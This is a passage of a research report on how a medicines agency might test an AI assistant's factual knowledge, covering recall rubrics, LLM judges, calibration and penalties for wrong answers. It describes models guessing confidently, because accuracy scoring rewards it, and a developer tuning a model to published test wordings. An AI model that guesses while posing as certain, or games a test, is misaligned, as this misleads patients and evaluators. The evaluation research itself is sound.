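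Developers can also prepare for a test without training on its questions. Yandex found web pages that answered its benchmark questions and used them only to check what its collection lacked, keeping them out of the training data. More than 60% of these pages were missing from the collection, so Yandex added a wider range of factual pages. It then judged its changes partly by scores on factual benchmarks. This is legitimate development, but a team that keeps the changes that raise a score will tend to get a model that suits that test better than other tests.

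Under requirement use, the agency wants developers to teach their models the facts well, and the form of the training material affects how much a model learns. In a small experiment with encyclopedia pages, Yandex compared several kinds of extra training. Training on question-and-answer pairs alone did only 0.1 percentage points better than repeating the original pages. Combining the original pages with questions and rewritten versions gained 6.9 points. The agency should therefore publish the leaflets and explanations behind its 2,000 facts, as well as the questions and answers.

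It also has to decide how much of the test to publish. The table compares the main options.

| Type of set | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can challenge a gold answer or point out an omission | Developers can train on the exact wording |
| Private | Developers cannot prepare for the exact questions | Outsiders cannot check the answers, and testing through a company's service shows that company the questions |
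| Rotating | Each new set of questions is unfamiliar to the models | Writing it costs money, and scores from different sets are hard to compare |

FACTS combines the first two. Kaggle, a data science website, owns the private questions and runs the tests (Google DeepMind, 2025). Kaggle belongs to Google, whose model came first in the published results, so a buyer might prefer a more independent custodian.

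*LiveBrowseComp* is a rotating set. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before its designers built it, and every model it tested got less than 2% right without search. The designers also left out widely reported events, since models can pick these up within days. This works well for testing search, but it would leave the agency with a list of recent and obscure facts, when most of the facts patients depend on are older and better known.

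To get most of the benefits, the agency should publish all 2,000 facts but keep the test wordings private. Developers need to know what the requirement is, and doctors need to be able to challenge it. The agency should replace the wordings for each round, which costs far less than finding new facts. To test the rest of the assistant's knowledge as well, it needs a private sample of facts that are not on the list.

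Comparing the assistant's scores on published and private wordings would show whether it has learned the facts or only the expected replies. If it gets 99% of questions right in the published wordings and 91% in the private ones, the developer has probably trained on the published examples. The agency should apply its pass mark to the 91%, since patients will not phrase their questions like the examples.

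## Scoring long answers for the facts they must contain

Most patients' questions call for more than one fact. Someone on a blood thinner may ask whether an antifungal is safe to take, and a good answer would include the danger of bleeding, the symptoms to watch for and what to take instead. An assistant that can state each of these facts when asked directly may still leave one out. To test for this, evaluators can write a small reference set for each question, listing the facts a good answer must include.

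### Vital facts at TREC

The method dates back more than twenty years to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that NIST organises. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". An assessor read all the responses and listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either clearly contained or clearly did not. The assessor then marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to include it. For the actor Christopher Reeve, the list had six facts, three of them vital: his acting, his accident and his treatment. One response gave the first two and his activism, which was not vital, so its coverage of the vital facts was 2/3.

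Scoring only coverage would reward a system for returning every document it had. Voorhees therefore penalised responses longer than 100 characters per listed fact they contained.

Two assessors made their own lists for every question, and their scores ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for two that were nearly tied. But the second assessor's scores were higher for all eight. With a pass mark of 0.6, two systems would have passed under the first assessor and five under the second. TREC compares systems, so it only needed the rankings to agree, but a health agency with a pass mark would also need the scores to agree.

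TREC adopted the method in 2003 and called the remaining facts "okay". According to NIST's *Proceedings*, TREC scored definition questions separately from those that asked for a short fact or a list. In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) asked nine more people to label the facts from three years of questions as vital or okay. They compared the resulting rankings with the official ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The average τ for each year was between 0.88 and 0.92.

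The scores again varied much more than the rankings. With the official labels, the median system scored zero on 41 of the 64 questions from 2004. With the other nine people's labels, that number ranged from 29 to 49. Zeros were common because some questions had very few vital facts. The only vital fact for the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a thorough description without that date would score zero.

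Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed weighting each fact by the number of people who called it vital, then dividing by the highest number for that question. For AARP, an American organisation for older people, the fact that it is the largest seniors' organisation had a weight of 1.0, and the fact that volunteers do most of its work had a weight of 0.2. With w for a fact's weight:

coverage = sum of w over the facts in the answer / sum of w over all listed facts

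They found that about five assessors were enough. This makes sense for definitions, where importance is largely a matter of opinion. But in medicine, two reviewers out of ten may call a fact vital because they are kidney specialists who know of a danger the other eight have never encountered. The agency should ask those two for their reasons before it gives the fact a weight of 0.2.

### What doctors said an answer must have

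*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to 1,212 questions that patients had asked on K Health, an online medical service. Six doctors used medical reference works to write full answers to 201 of them, and another doctor reviewed the answers. A second group of six doctors split the answers into 1,589 statements, starting from a draft by GPT-4. They labelled 892 statements "must have", because a patient needed to know them, and the other 697 "nice to have". This took about 450 hours of skilled work, or more than two hours per answered question.

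The doctors settled the labels by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. If doctors disagree at the rate found in TREC, another panel could have produced noticeably different scores.

The main score is the percentage of must-have statements that an answer contains. GPT-4 scored highest, at 67.7%, when given three sample answers. A second score counts the doctors' statements that an answer contradicts. One model's answer included the claim that Buspar, an anxiety medicine, and Zoloft, an antidepressant, have no known major interactions. The doctors had written that the combination may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. Manes and colleagues attribute the error partly to gaps in public medical sources. The model seems to have treated the missing information as evidence of safety, in effect applying the closed-world assumption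 to an incomplete source.

The second score misses any false statement on a subject the doctors did not mention. For example, an invented side effect lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the listed statements.

### Weighting facts by importance

Two hours of a doctor's time per question is expensive, so *Beyond Precision* automates the whole process:

1. Software retrieves documents relevant to the question from a source such as Wikipedia or a search engine.
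2. A language model extracts short, separate facts from them, and software merges duplicates.
3. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the subject).
4. Software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to give the fact's importance.
5. A model checks which facts the answer contains.

With r for relevance and s for salience, and both counting equally:

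importance = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the facts in the answer / importance of all the facts

The ratings below are for an invented question about taking a blood thinner with an antifungal.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Patients who take both need extra blood tests | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
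| The antifungal stays in the body for days after the last dose | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| The blood thinner prevents clots | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| The antifungal treats thrush | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |

An answer with every fact except the first has an unweighted recall of 4/5, or 80%, and a weighted recall of 5/7, or 71%. Weighting rightly lowers the score, but 71% still looks high for an answer that leaves out the danger.

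The salience and relevance ratings also overlap. *Beyond Precision* defines salience as centrality to the subject, but its instructions to the rating model define it as importance for answering the question, which is close to relevance.

The paper tested six models on three sets of prompts. It concludes that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on one set, LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision. The precision figures are also hard to interpret. No model exceeded 14.1% precision on biographies, and the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims. With only about 11 reference facts per biography, much of the shortfall probably came from having too little evidence. The result more useful to the agency is that models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full set.

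### When the key claim is wrong

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary scores reflect an error in the most important fact. GPT-4o answered each of 6,733 questions with a paragraph, then made two altered copies of each paragraph, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, it first answered Apache. One copy left out the sentence with the answer, and the other began by calling him Sioux.

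Their VITAL metrics use importance labels in two ways. For precision, a model splits the answer into claims, ranks them by importance to the question and labels some of them vital. For recall, a model draws up a list of facts from source documents and labels those too. The metrics then count only the vital items:

vital precision = vital claims that the evidence supports / all vital claims in the answer

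vital recall = vital facts that the answer contains / all vital facts on the list

Two stricter measures flag the whole answer, one if any vital claim is unsupported and the other if any vital fact is missing. The table gives average results for questions with a single answer.

| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
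| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers flagged for a missing vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Ordinary precision fell by only six points when the key fact was false, because that fact was one of about 22 claims. It did not fall when the key fact was missing, because deleting a true sentence does not make the remaining claims less accurate. Vital precision fell by 24 points when the key fact was false, and vital recall fell by 25 points when it was missing.

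The flags are much less useful for judging individual answers. The flag for a missing vital fact appeared on 68% of the answers that lacked the key fact, but also on 54% of the unaltered ones. For open-ended requests, such as a short biography, it appeared on 87% of unaltered answers. Some of those answers probably had real faults, but an agency could not reject nearly nine in ten answers on this basis. Wanner and colleagues explain that it is unclear which facts about a person matter most, so the model labels many as vital and almost every answer lacks at least one. GPT-4o also both altered the answers and labelled the facts, which may have made the altered facts easier to detect than another model's errors.

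### Lists from which any selection will do

All these methods treat a good answer as a collection of separate facts, each either present or missing. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong description for most questions. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question comes with a photograph of a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

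For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro researched the subject on the web and drafted a description of a complete answer, which human annotators checked and revised. The description can contain single facts, strict lists in which every item is necessary, flexible lists in which only a sufficient number of items is necessary, processes whose steps must be in order, and relationships between things. Every item belongs to one of three tiers of importance: Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context. Fixed rules turn each description into about 15 separate checks, because models grade narrow checks more consistently than complicated criteria.

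A judging model marks each check as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. With M, P, S and C for the numbers of each, the score for a tier is:

score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

If a tier has ten checks, an answer that meets eight and misses two scores 8/10, or 0.80, while one that meets eight and contradicts two scores (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.33. The formula therefore treats a contradiction as much worse than an omission, as the agency's separate limit on wrong answers does.

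The overall score gives Answer-Critical checks a weight of 0.6, Valuable ones 0.3 and Context ones 0.1. A typical question has about six Answer-Critical checks. If an answer contradicts one of the six and meets every other check, its Answer-Critical score is (5 − 2)/(5 + 2), or 0.43, and its overall score is 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 66%. An answer that met every other check could therefore describe a dangerous combination as safe and still score 66%.

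That is higher than the 58.7% averaged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models. Its average was 73.7% when the question named the subject, so that the model did not have to recognise it in a photograph. With photographs, its answers missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. In BeQu, models also left out much more than they got wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as judge, with scores within two points. A third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher, enough to change which models pass a fixed mark. Changing the judge can't remove any advantage Gemini 3.1 Pro got from drafting the checks, since a model's answers are likely to include the facts it would list.

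Flexible lists appear in 86% of the questions, and they expose a limit of any fixed list of required facts. Suppose a patient asks the invented assistant which hay-fever tablets do not cause drowsiness, and 12 products qualify. An answer that names three of them is perfectly good. It would fail if the list required all 12, but if the list required none, an answer that named no product would pass. The requirement applies to the number of products and not to any one of them. With L for the listed facts and A for the facts in the answer, the two kinds of requirement are:

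strict list: every fact in L is also in A

flexible list: at least N facts in L are also in A

This limits what a fixed list can require of a single answer, but the agency can still require a model to know about all 12 tablets by asking about each one separately and requiring 12 correct replies. GAMUT's questions are also exploratory, so flexible lists are probably less common among questions about doses and interactions than in GAMUT.

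Some medical requirements fit neither form. In *K-QA*, a doctor recommended one of two types of blood-pressure medicine, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, for patients with diabetes. A rule requiring "at least one of the two" would accept an answer that recommended both together, which the doctor advised against. The panel therefore wrote a single must-have statement that required one or the other "but not both".

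A flexible list can be incomplete too. If GAMUT lists seven dishes and an answer names an eighth that also qualifies, the answer gets no credit for it. The list's makers therefore still have to estimate its set recall, and now they have to do so for every question.

### Judges that miss what is missing

Scoring also requires deciding whether a long answer contains a given fact, which is difficult when the answer uses different words. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) divides this task into three stages. It splits the answer into self-contained facts. Then, for each reference fact, it selects the most likely matches, first by similar wording and then by similar meaning. Finally, a language model decides whether these matches, alone or together, establish the reference fact.

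They compared this with a single prompt that gave the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, all the facts at once. On the standard test cases, the F1 score rose from 0.52 with the single prompt to 0.86 on one set of list questions and from 0.36 to 0.80 on another, but only from 0.42 to 0.53 on questions from experts. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. The correct labels came from another language model, which had agreed well with human judgments on a small sample.

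People and models disagreed mainly about partial matches. One answer described where the town of Pittston is but did not mention Luzerne County, which was in the reference. The human annotators accepted it, but the models did not. The agency would face the same question if an answer told a patient to take the arthritis medicine "every Monday" without adding "and never daily". It should decide in advance whether such an answer is enough and write the decision into the check.

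Without a list, judging models are poor at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it had something added or altered. They then tested eight judge designs, which read the transcript and a note and looked for problems.

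The main measure is how often a judge gives the faulty note a lower score than the correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would get 0.5. The eight judge designs got between 0.79 and 0.94 for additions or alterations, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. When judges saw one note at a time, the two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of them but also flagged 32% of the correct notes.

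Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the question and taking several votes did not help much. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note worked better. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions while flagging 2.7% of the correct notes, and another caught 36.9% while flagging 6.2%. This is a real improvement, but even the second version missed more than 60% of the omissions.

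The judges in the main comparison all came from one model family and ran without extended reasoning. A Gemini judge that used reasoning caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though it too was much better at spotting additions and alterations. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of each type of error, with similar rates for omissions and other errors.

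These results favour a list of must-have facts, since it replaces an open question about omissions with specific checks. But they also suggest it is risky to have a model check the list itself, because the reviewer must answer the same open question about what is missing, without a transcript to compare the list with. Expert answers are not a safe substitute for a transcript either. The study audited 98 reference notes by clinicians, and every one differed materially from its own transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 such discrepancies per note.

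Models also need a written definition of importance. When two models graded the severity of the same details without one, their Cohen's kappa was 0.177 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two models that followed a written guide reached 0.662. The two pairs involved different models and details, so the guide may not explain all of the difference. Still, an agency that asks a model to pick out "must have" facts without defining the term will probably get unstable labels.

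### Choosing questions instead of facts

Making a list for each question simplifies the problem of scope. "Important side effects" are hard to define in general, but a pharmacist can say what a patient asking about a particular combination of drugs needs to know. This approach helps most with narrow questions, because a broad request such as "tell me about my new medicine" brings the problem back, as the VITAL results for biographies suggest.

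The larger choice is then which questions to include, and the methods used to choose them for existing sets would not suit a medicines agency. TREC's assessors found their subjects by searching news articles, and GAMUT's questions depend on what people photographed. The questions in *K-QA* came from real patients, but 83% of the users were 45 or younger and fewer than 4% were over 60, the group that generally takes the most medicines. Manes and colleagues also kept only questions that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history. That made the answers easier to mark but excluded many of the cases in which an interaction or a kidney problem would matter.

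If no question calls for a must-know fact, that fact goes untested, however carefully doctors write the lists. Suppose the invented agency writes 500 questions with an average of six must-have facts each. That makes 3,000 entries, more than the 2,000 facts on its main list, but common warnings will recur across many questions. If the entries include only 900 different facts from the main list, the other 1,100 are not tested.

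The agency can find these gaps by matching every fact on the main list to the questions that should bring it out, and fill them by writing new questions. It then needs the main list to set the scope, and a list for each question to test whether the assistant mentions a fact that a patient needs but has not asked for. For example, if a patient asks whether the weekly arthritis medicine is safe with alcohol, the panel has to decide whether a good answer must also warn against taking the medicine daily. Someone who takes it daily by mistake may never ask about that, so the warning should be a must-have, and an answer without it should fail regardless of its total score.

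## Measuring calibration instead of coverage

A list protects patients only from the mistakes its compilers thought to test for. By the agency's two-list estimate, about 40 serious interactions were still missing from its merged list, and a patient could ask about any of them. Because nobody can write down every fact a model might need, supporters of the main alternative to a reference set ask instead that a model express uncertainty when it lacks the answer. An assistant that replied "I'm not sure, please ask a pharmacist" to questions about all 40 interactions would be safe on every one, even though nobody had identified them.

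Evaluators can test a model's calibration by asking how confident it is in its answers and comparing that confidence with its accuracy. They can also let it decline to answer and count how often it answers wrongly.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The standard illustration is a weather forecaster. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages, she is calibrated. To test a model in the same way, an evaluator groups its answers by stated confidence and checks what share of each group is right. With n for the number of answers in a group, N for the total, c for the group's stated confidence and a for the share that are right:

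calibration error = sum over groups of (n / N) × (c − a)²

Another common version, expected calibration error, averages the plain gaps between c and a instead of their squares.

The Brier score grades answers one at a time. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. When all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts. With A for the overall share of right answers:

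Brier score = calibration error − resolution + A × (1 − A)

resolution = sum over groups of (n / N) × (a − A)²

Resolution is high when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones. The last term depends only on how often the model is right overall.

Suppose three invented assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
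|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 90% for 750 answers, 10% for the other 250 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The assistant that gives 70% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a patient tell its 700 right answers from its 300 wrong ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. The last assistant in the table is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because the agency could remove 225 wrong answers and lose only 25 right ones by withholding every answer given with 10% confidence.

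Calibration error can mislead in the other direction too. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has no calibration error, while one that gives only right answers with 0% confidence has the largest error possible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use these two cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods from a model. An agency that measures confidence should therefore look at resolution as well.

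### Why a calibrated predictor makes things up

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper seems to rule out the alternative altogether, since it suggests that a calibrated model cannot avoid falsehoods. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the training text would let anyone work them out. What a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, whereas 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule.
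2. Any training text leaves out many arbitrary facts. The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of further statements that would be new, based on the share of facts that appear exactly once.
3. A model that predicts text well will produce new statements about as often as real text contains them.
4. The model has no way to tell which new statements are true, and there are far more plausible false ones than true ones. Most of its new statements will therefore be false.

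The simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of possible training texts. With n for the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7 / √n

It assumes that the training text has no errors and at most one fact per document, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

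"Calibrated" here means that a model produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text. This differs from the forecaster's sense and has nothing to do with the confidence the model states. A model that has never seen a certain person's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities accurately describe its ignorance, but if it picks a date at random, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The same probabilities would be a good reason to reply "I don't know". The theorem applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, before the further training that turns it into an assistant, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

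Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may decline. They showed that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one. Any text predictor can act as a classifier if an evaluator counts a response as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If V is the set of valid responses, E is the set of plausible errors and δ is a measure of miscalibration, then:

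error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The classifier's test is half valid responses and half errors. For birthdays the model has never seen, the classifier can do little better than call everything an error, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 100%. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it avoids the bound only because its δ is very large.

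The extended version also makes the bound useful for birthdays. Each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term in the 2023 formula is 300 / 364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is above zero only if more than 82% of birthday facts appear once. The 2025 version replaces that term with 2 / 364, about half a point. If 20% of birthday facts appear once among 100 million training examples, a calibrated predictor should get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the bound, so no proof could raise the bound much.

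Later work has qualified the result. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often. It also shows that one version of the 2023 bound, which makes weaker assumptions, guarantees nothing once the training text has more documents than there are unseen statements for each true one. For birthdays, that would take only a few hundred documents. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally, and their results largely agreed with the theory. When they then deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, the models hallucinated less. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that developers could estimate hallucination rates from simple counts of their training data, provided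 the model is calibrated well enough.

For the agency, the theory suggests which facts models are most at risk of getting wrong. The maximum dose of a common painkiller appears on thousands of pages, so the theorem does not imply that errors about it are unavoidable. The risk is much greater for an interaction described in a single case report. However, repetition does not guarantee accuracy. Models have often invented book and article titles, even though real titles usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks store such information.

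### Grading that rewards guessing

Many assistants guess even when they could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. When a right answer gets one point and everything else gets none, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, may score declining lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

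Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. That ranking reflects willingness to guess more than knowledge. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

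These results establish that accuracy rewards guessing. They are weaker evidence that this reward is why hallucinations persist, because developers also use tests that penalise errors, and nobody has observed a developer rejecting a more cautious model because of its accuracy score. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

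### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to earn this much by answering:

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If an evaluator wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, then t = L / (1 + L), and solving for L gives:

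L = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

(The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, which is a slip. The 2026 version has the correct figure.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold or the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, as some examinations do. An evaluator can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises. They call this behavioural calibration. It tests when the model chooses to answer, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage.

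In their 2026 experiment, four models answered SimpleQA's questions with and without a check in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results when the scoring was not stated and when the instructions set out scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1. The scores in the last two columns run from −1 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with check | Score at a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
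|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the check, every model had lower accuracy but a higher score when errors were penalized. Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more often at higher penalties, but without the check all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them.

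Other researchers are trying to make models act on their own uncertainty. *I-CALM* (2026) adds the payoffs and norms of truthfulness and humility to the model's instructions, without changing the model itself. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trains models to reply "I'm not sure" to questions where they gave their own answer a low probability. In the models it studied, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 86% of the time (a measure called AUROC), where chance would give 50%. This makes the probability a useful signal, but too weak to rely on for doses.

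Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the use and the users. The agency has one use and knows its users, so it could set penalties this way. The penalty might be 99 for a wrong answer about a blood thinner and 3 for one about sugar in a cough syrup.

### AA-Omniscience and its net score

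AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of 1 to a closed-book test. The instructions tell the model that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer, though they do not state the penalty. A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main result is a net score between −100 and 100:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

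A second measure, the hallucination rate, looks only at the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus, and its net score was about −10.

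On the revised set, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the top net score, 67, with 79% of answers right. The two records are not directly comparable because the October 2026 revision changed the questions and lowered most models' scores, so comparing them may well understate the improvement since 2025.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model fails to get right, while a patient's risk also depends on how many of those there are. Claude Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is about 57% of the 21% it fails to get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. The lowest rate on the revised set is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. An assistant that got 1,980 of the agency's 2,000 facts right and the other 20 wrong would have a hallucination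 rate of 100%, while one that got 200 right, got 180 wrong and declined 1,620 would have a rate of 10%.

The net score has a different weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models at launch, though even the model that declined most often answered 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, so that a model that answered every question and got half right would score 25 instead of 0. That would make sense for a general ranking, but it would encourage guessing about medicines. The agency would do better to keep a high penalty and separately require a minimum number of right answers.

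### Two models with nearly the same score

A single score also doesn't show how heavily the evaluator chose to penalize wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and we calculate their scores in the same way as the net score but with different penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 210 | 90 | 49 | 7 | −119 |
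| Model B | 500 | 20 | 480 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

The two models are practically tied at a penalty of 1, but model B is far ahead at a penalty of 3. Model A gives 390 more answers than model B, 200 of them right and 190 wrong. The scores are therefore equal at a penalty of 200 / 190, or about 1.05, and model B scores better at any higher penalty. Model A's extra answers are worth having only if the user accepts a 51% chance of being right.

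A quiz player should choose model A and a patient should choose model B, but neither model would meet the agency's illustrative requirement. Model B is wrong on 2% of questions, twice the limit, and the table doesn't show whether the 480 questions it declined include one about the maximum dose of a common painkiller.

### What the alternative takes for granted

Measuring calibration requires known answers, just as measuring coverage does. An evaluator cannot work out what share of a model's 80%-confidence answers are right without knowing which ones are right. Even the method that trained models on their own probabilities, with no labelled answers, needed a judge to grade the results. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes that strict marking can reject valid answers. When this happens, the model looks overconfident because of a fault in the answer key.

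High penalties magnify these faults. If 3% of the gold answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70 at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 99, it scores 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2, well below a program that always declines. At threshold t, such a model can outscore that program only if the error rate of the gold answers is below 1 − t.

A model's calibration also depends on which questions it is asked. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. The benchmark's designers then delete 500 questions that were easy for other models, and this model had answered 480 of those correctly. It now has 320 right out of the remaining 500, or 64%, and looks badly overconfident. Most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, and some of that error probably arose because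 its designers looked for questions that models would fail. SimpleQA's writers also chose questions that a leading model had got wrong, so the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 may exaggerate how overconfident those four models are on ordinary questions.

Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration on the facts that matter. Suppose the medicines assistant states 90% confidence in every answer. It gets 1,520 of the 1,600 facts about common medicines right (95%) and 280 of the 400 about rare ones (70%). Its total is 1,800 out of 2,000, or exactly 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated on the list as a whole but overconfident by 20 percentage points for patients with rare diseases.

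The most serious objection is that an assistant can be well calibrated without knowing the facts. It could decline every question about the weekly arthritis medicine, or give the right answer with 10% confidence, and lose nothing as long as answers at that confidence are right 10% of the time. But a patient who takes the medicine daily by mistake needs the warning, and a well-calibrated "I'm not sure" may not stop them. Asking a pharmacist instead is a fair solution for most facts, but not for those that the agency called must-know because patients act on them without asking anyone else.

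The claim that the alternative covers unlisted facts also needs qualifying, because test questions can come only from facts that somebody knows. An assistant's caution about documented interactions is some evidence that it would be cautious about the 40 that the agency has missed, but nobody can test this until someone finds them.

### Whether calibration carries over between subjects

The alternative would take much less work if a model that was well calibrated in one field was also well calibrated in others. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Beyond Confidence*. They tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and several languages, with about 400 questions per domain at each of two levels of difficulty. After each response, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as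 the effort the task had taken and its own ability.

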